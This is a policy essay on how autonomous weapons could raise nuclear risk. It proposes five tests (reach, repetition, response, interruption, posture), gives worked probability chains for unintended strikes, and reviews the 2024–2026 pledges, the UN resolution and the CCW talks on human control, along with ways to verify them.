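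Taiwan's slow adoption of drones may reflect prestige, habit or a shortage of factories instead of concern about safety. American analysts have urged Taiwan since 2008 to buy many small, mobile weapons, but according to CNAS it has committed $16 billion to eight submarines and $8.1 billion to 66 new F-16s. The United States has also been slow to deliver some of the weapons that Taiwan ordered, and CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* lists Altius drones in the backlog. Taiwan's government could overcome these obstacles without testing the drones more carefully.

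Cheap weapons may also receive less testing because each failure costs little. A navy that plans to use thousands of drones can accept that many will miss, whereas losing one expensive submarine would deprive it of much of its fleet. But a drone that attacks the wrong country's ship matters far more for nuclear risk than one that misses and falls into the sea. A programme can meet its target for hits while largely neglecting this rarer error.

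Suppose a drone completes 300 realistic tests without attacking a wrong target. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows only that its error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, using 200,000 drones would result in 2,000 attacks on wrong targets. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 faultless tests, and enemy deception could still make the drones perform worse in war.

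Leaders who want control can have reason to choose machines as well as people. Horowitz suggests that a leader who fears a coup might prefer a few loyal officers commanding many robots to a large army. Such a leader could believe that autonomy increases his political control even if it makes accidents in battle more likely.

The argument from caution is therefore strongest when a government has time to test a weapon and an error would obviously endanger that government. It is weaker when a war is going badly, a rival seems about to gain an advantage, or the weapon is so cheap that its owner hardly notices a failure. Records of how many autonomous weapons Pentagon reviewers had rejected or sent back for more tests, and how often officials had waived the review, would be a better test of the argument than policy statements.

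## How to tell a tactical autonomy risk from a strategic one

Trials can show how often an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target, but not whether such a mistake could endanger the peace between nuclear-armed states. A gun that often misfires may pose no such danger, while an unarmed vessel that works perfectly may pose a serious one. Five tests help to tell tactical risks from strategic ones:

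1. Reach: can the system reach nuclear forces, warning systems or national leaders?
2. Repetition: can one fault recur across many units?
3. Response: does the opponent respond automatically or because of a prior commitment?
4. Interruption: can a person stop the system within its operating cycle, the time it takes to choose a target and attack?
5. Posture: does the system's mere existence change how a rival deploys its nuclear weapons or plans to use them?

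These five tests are a synthesis of arguments from several strategists, including Acton, Horowitz, and Altmann and Sauer. Nobody has checked the set against past crises.

### What the tests measure

A system's reach depends on what it can help destroy or disable, as well as on its range. A reconnaissance drone has reach if it passes a launcher's position to a missile, and a computer program has it if it can disable a warning satellite. Reach extends further when nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, for example by sharing equipment. SIPRI gives the example of Russia's Iskander, a launcher for short-range missiles that may carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A drone without the range to hit a strategic missile base might still destroy a nuclear-capable launcher near the front.

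Repetition matters because every copy of a program contains the same errors. If ten patrol boats each have a worn cable, the cables will probably fail at different times. If all ten boats run software that misreads a certain radar signal, they may all open fire on the day an enemy ship transmits it, and the enemy would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

How an opponent responds to an attack depends on its own procedures and public commitments. Launch on warning, pre-delegation and automated retaliation reduce the chance that a leader will recognise a mistake in time. A public threat can have a similar but milder effect, because a leader who has promised to punish any attack on a warning radar loses credibility by ignoring one. The same weapon can therefore become more dangerous when a rival changes its procedures.

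The important measure of how well people can interrupt a system is the number of attacks it makes before they stop it, which is its rate of attack multiplied by the time they take to do so. A system that orders 120 strikes an hour will order 30 in the 15 minutes its staff might need to notice a fault, understand it and switch the system off. People can't stop a drone in the last seconds of its flight, but it makes only one attack.

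The posture test is the hardest to apply, because governments rarely explain why they have moved missiles or rewritten plans. China's nuclear build-up, for instance, has several plausible causes. Posture is also the only test by which a weapon can count as a strategic risk even if it is never used or doesn't work.

The tests don't carry equal weight, so counting the bad answers would be misleading. A bad answer on posture alone makes a system a strategic risk, because a rival that adopts launch on warning has made nuclear war more likely whatever happens next. Reach alone is not enough, because ordinary cruise missiles have it too. A system with reach becomes a strategic risk when repetition, an automatic response or difficulty interrupting it removes a chance to correct a mistake. A system without reach can still start a conventional war, but nuclear use would then depend on later decisions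 or on other weapons.

### Five systems compared

The table applies the tests to five kinds of system. The answers are judgements about typical designs, and a particular model could differ.

| System | Reach | Repetition | Response | Interruption | Posture | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in defence gun | No | Yes, but ships rarely meet the same conditions at once | Unlikely | Not before the first burst | No | Tactical |
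| Drone with terminal guidance against vehicles | Rarely | Yes | Unlikely | Not in the last seconds | No | Mostly tactical |
| Swarm hunting mobile launchers | Yes | Yes | Likely if the rival launches on warning | Hardly, once it attacks | Yes | Strategic |
| Uncrewed vessel trailing missile submarines | Yes | Yes | Depends on the submarine's orders | Only while it receives messages | Yes | Strategic |
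| Theatre-wide strike manager | Yes, through other weapons | Yes, across all the units it directs | Likely if it strikes nuclear-related targets | Only if it works slowly | Possibly | Strategic |

The close-in gun is the fastest of the five and fires with the least human involvement, yet it poses the smallest strategic risk. It might shoot down a friendly aircraft and kill the crew, but it defends only the few kilometres around its ship, an area that seldom contains anything a nuclear arsenal depends on.

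With terminal guidance, an operator picks a vehicle and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, when jamming may cut the radio link. The risk could change from tactical to strategic without any change to the drone's software. For example, a larger battery might bring a missile base within range, or an enemy might move Iskander missiles close to the front.

A swarm built to hunt launchers is a strategic risk by every test. The earlier search calculations suggest that it would miss many launchers, but a rival's posture depends on what it fears the swarm could do.

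An autonomous vessel that trails enemy submarines may carry no weapon, in which case the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to it. It still matters because, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains, trailing submarines can look attractive tactically, but its larger effect is to weaken a rival's confidence that it could retaliate. A captain who orders such a patrol may see it only as a useful tracking exercise.

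A theatre-wide strike manager is software that assigns targets to aircraft, missiles and drones across a whole region. If its database lists a nuclear warning radar as an ordinary air-defence radar, the software may assign that radar as a target to any unit it directs. If officers approve each strike, the software is a decision-support system and has the weaknesses described earlier.

These answers do not show how much of the risk comes from autonomy. One way to find out is to imagine the same system with a person controlling each unit. A rival would fear a remotely piloted swarm just as much if it worked, so autonomy matters there mainly because it makes a large swarm practical and helps it survive jamming. Autonomy matters more directly in the strike manager, because hundreds of separate human planners would work more slowly and would not all make the same mistake.

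### A chain of small probabilities

Suppose that a campaign involves 1,000 engagements and that 0.1% of them end in an unintended strike. Of those strikes, 1% touch nuclear assets, meaning nuclear forces, warning systems or the leaders who control them. In 0.1% of those cases, nobody corrects the error before it leads to nuclear use. These figures are invented. The chance that the campaign leads to nuclear use in this way is about

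1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. The campaign produces one unintended strike on average, and it almost always remains a local accident.

Now suppose that every unintended strike touches nuclear assets, as might happen with armed drones sent to watch missile bases. The chance becomes

1,000 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. The drones make mistakes exactly as often as before, so a reviewer who looked only at their error rate would see no difference. Yet they are 100 times as dangerous.

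Neither figure is negligible if the fighting continues. At 300 engagements a day, roughly the number of long-range drones that Ukraine was launching in August 2026, a state would reach 1,000 engagements in less than four days and about 110,000 in a year. The yearly risk would be about 1 in 900 for the first figure and about 10% for the second.

In this chain, reach determines how many unintended strikes involve nuclear assets. Response and interruption affect whether people can correct an error, and interruption also limits how many strikes follow the first. The chain excludes posture because a rival can change its nuclear posture without any strike, so the calculation may miss the largest danger of a submarine-trailing vessel.

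### Why the links may not be independent

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors occur separately and that campaigns are much alike. But shared software can make errors occur together. Suppose that 99 campaigns out of 100 have no unintended strikes, but in the remaining one a faulty update causes 100 such strikes. The average is still one per campaign, and if each error is as easy to correct as before, the overall risk stays at about 1 in 100,000.

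But 100 strikes in an afternoon look like an offensive, and a government under attack may not believe that an update caused them. If the chance that an error goes uncorrected rises from 0.1% to 10%, the risk averaged over all campaigns becomes

0.01 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. The weapon's average error rate has not changed, so trials that measured only the average would miss this increase.

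A crisis can also make every link in the chain more likely at the same time. Jamming confuses the drones, launchers leave their bases and mix with other traffic, and governments stop believing each other's explanations. If this multiplies each of the three original percentages by ten, the risk for one campaign rises a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

If one campaign in ten takes place in such a crisis, each percentage averages 1.9 times its normal value. Multiplying these averages gives a risk of about 1 in 15,000 per campaign. The correct average is about 1 in 1,000, because the percentages rise together in a crisis and nearly all the risk comes from those campaigns.

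Enemies also make failures less likely to be independent. They look for conditions that make a weapon fail and create them on purpose, so trials under random conditions can understate the risk. A third country might even want to provoke an unintended strike between two rivals.

The same features that make an error more dangerous can sometimes make it easier to clear up. If 50 drones dive into the same empty field, the fault may be obvious to both sides. A strike near a nuclear base might get two leaders on the telephone within minutes, whereas the sinking of a patrol boat might wait for a naval inquiry. Armed forces can partly measure how often their weapons err and can map what lies within range, but they have almost no data on how often a government would fail to recognise that a strike on its nuclear forces was a mistake.

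### Pledges about nuclear launch

States have drawn their clearest line at the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) quotes the White House's wording and reports that China's official summary echoed it.

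The statement rules out a machine that decides by itself to launch, but not launch on warning or pre-delegation. A president who approves a launch within two minutes on the advice of faulty software is still a human making the decision, and so is an officer who has been given authority in advance. The statement does not cover conventional weapons.

France and Britain have made a broader promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Judging whether a missile alarm is real seems to be one of those actions. The United States made a similar promise in its 2022 nuclear policy, so its joint statement with China covers less than it had already promised alone. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and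 Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and asked them to report voluntarily on how they carry out these policies, without prejudice to national security.

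The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that an earlier committee vote was 115 to 8. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, calls this pattern significant.

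Those votes don't show that the opponents want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, France and Britain all voted against the resolution, although its preamble notes their promises to keep humans in control. The preamble also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and the resolution asks for information about very secret systems. A government could object to either while keeping people in charge. Still, General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the states whose conduct this one is meant to change do not support it.

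### "Major military actions"

A newer understanding between the United States and China may extend to conventional war. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. He referred to AI as "SI", short for "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration prefers.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent making what amount to three different promises. The broadest is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". A narrower one is that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and the third is that neither side should launch a major operation "without a human being involved". A general who orders an offensive and then leaves every strike to software would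 keep the third promise but break the first.

China's account is less specific. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments also have to decide which actions count as major.

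If "major" refers to size, the understanding will not cover some of the most dangerous cases. A single drone strike on a nuclear warning radar is a small operation, and a vessel quietly following a submarine may not count as an operation at all. An artillery offensive with thousands of shells would count as major, though it might threaten no nuclear forces. The two governments could instead define a major action by its target, so that any attack on nuclear forces, warning systems or national leaders would require human approval, whatever its size.

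Russia is not part of this understanding, but on the same day it joined the United States and China in a declaration that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and gave no timetable. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

### The weapons convention

The broadest talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons on humanitarian grounds. Its members agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews.

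The agreement is a mandate to draft rules and does not itself set any. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

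A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the only five that voted against it as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement even if a large majority supports it.

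Even a strong treaty might do little to reduce strategic risk, because the talks concentrate on international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war. A missile launcher or warning radar is normally a lawful military target, so a swarm of autonomous weapons that destroyed a rival's launchers without harming a civilian might comply fully with that law while making nuclear war more likely.

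In a working paper for the experts, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, as opposed to a bridge that becomes a target because an army is using it. The restriction would protect civilians, but nuclear launchers are also military by nature, so autonomous weapons could still target them.

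Some provisions that would have helped with strategic risk have already been removed. In their September 2026 report, the experts say that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability or traceability, or the design and development of weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Reliable design makes a repeated fault less likely. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system did and why, would help a government prove that a strike was a mistake.

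Definitions will also decide what a treaty covers. A December 2025 draft, CCW GGE (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A system could qualify even if a person had set its target parameters. This description would cover an armed swarm and a strike manager that fires weapons by itself, but not an unarmed trailing vessel or a strike manager that waits for approval.

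States may disagree about human control even where the definition applies. In a United Nations transcript of the experts' meeting, Türkiye says the references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a weapon that nobody could stop after launch might still be acceptable.

### Which tests the lines cover

The table compares the four main lines with the five tests. It describes what each would cover if states kept to it.

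| Line | Reach | Repetition | Response | Interruption | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | No | Partly: no launch decided by a machine | Nuclear decision only | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | No | No | Partly: also covers supporting command systems | Nuclear command systems only | Slightly, if published policies reassure rivals |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | No | No | Unclear | "Major" actions, not yet defined | No |
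| Weapons-convention mandate, 2026 | No | Only if the drafters restore reliability | No | Possibly | No |

None of the four restricts which nuclear-related targets an autonomous system may threaten. States could partly fill this gap by promising that no autonomous system will attack nuclear forces, warning sensors or national command posts unless a person has approved that particular target. The promise would barely restrict military operations in most wars, but a state that planned to hunt launchers would refuse it. Entanglement would also make the protected objects hard to list, since a state might have to reveal which of its radars and missile units have nuclear roles. The promise would not limit surveillance, so protecting submarines would require separate limits on where uncrewed vessels may patrol.

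Horowitz suggests that the United States and China may also share an interest in agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems. Such agreements would close a gap in the Lima statement, which allows a person to approve a launch based only on a machine's output. Sixty countries have also endorsed a looser set of norms, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which Horowitz describes as a start on shared standards of behaviour.

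### How anyone could check

Arms-control treaties have usually limited things that satellites and inspectors can count, such as missiles and bombers. Human control over weapons is much harder to check. Even counting missiles and bombers has become harder to arrange. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

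Reach is the easiest of the five properties to observe. Flight tests show roughly how far a drone can go, and satellite images can show where a state bases it. States could partly verify a rule that kept certain vehicles away from missile bases or submarine patrol areas, although a state might not want to reveal where its submarines patrol. The proposed incidents agreement has a similar advantage.

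Inspecting software is less useful because a state could install an unrestricted autonomous mode on every drone the day after the inspectors left. Inspections could still find existing violations. Suppose a state promises to keep an operator in the loop for 1,000 drones but secretly gives 5% of them this mode. Inspectors who could recognise it would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one violation if they examined 20 drones at random, and about a 95% chance if they examined 60.

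Observers can use response time to catch some violations of a rule requiring human approval, but not to confirm compliance. If a coastal battery returns fire within half a second, no person can have approved that shot. If it takes 30 seconds, an officer may have approved it, or the software may have waited. Even if an officer did approve the shot, the approval may have been a hurried click.

Pledges about nuclear launch are harder still to check, because no state will show a rival its launch procedures. Resolution 80/23 provides only for voluntary reports. But intelligence agencies can at least compare a published policy with exercises, purchases and defectors' testimony. States are also less tempted to break such a pledge than a promise about conventional forces, as the earlier game between two automating states suggested.

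States could also prepare in advance to prove what happened in an incident. Before a patrol, a navy could give its rival a cryptographic hash of the control software, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the software. The hash would reveal nothing useful about how the software works. After a mistaken strike, the navy could show the software to an examiner both states had accepted, who would check that it matched the hash and look for the fault.

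That would prove the program was the one the navy had registered, but not that the vessel was running it. The vessel would also need a tamper-resistant recorder that stored the software version, the sensor data and any human commands. The navy might still refuse to hand over the recording because it could expose the navy's tactics. A deliberate attacker could also prepare a convincing fault in advance. The examination would probably take days, so both governments would have to agree beforehand to hold their fire during it.
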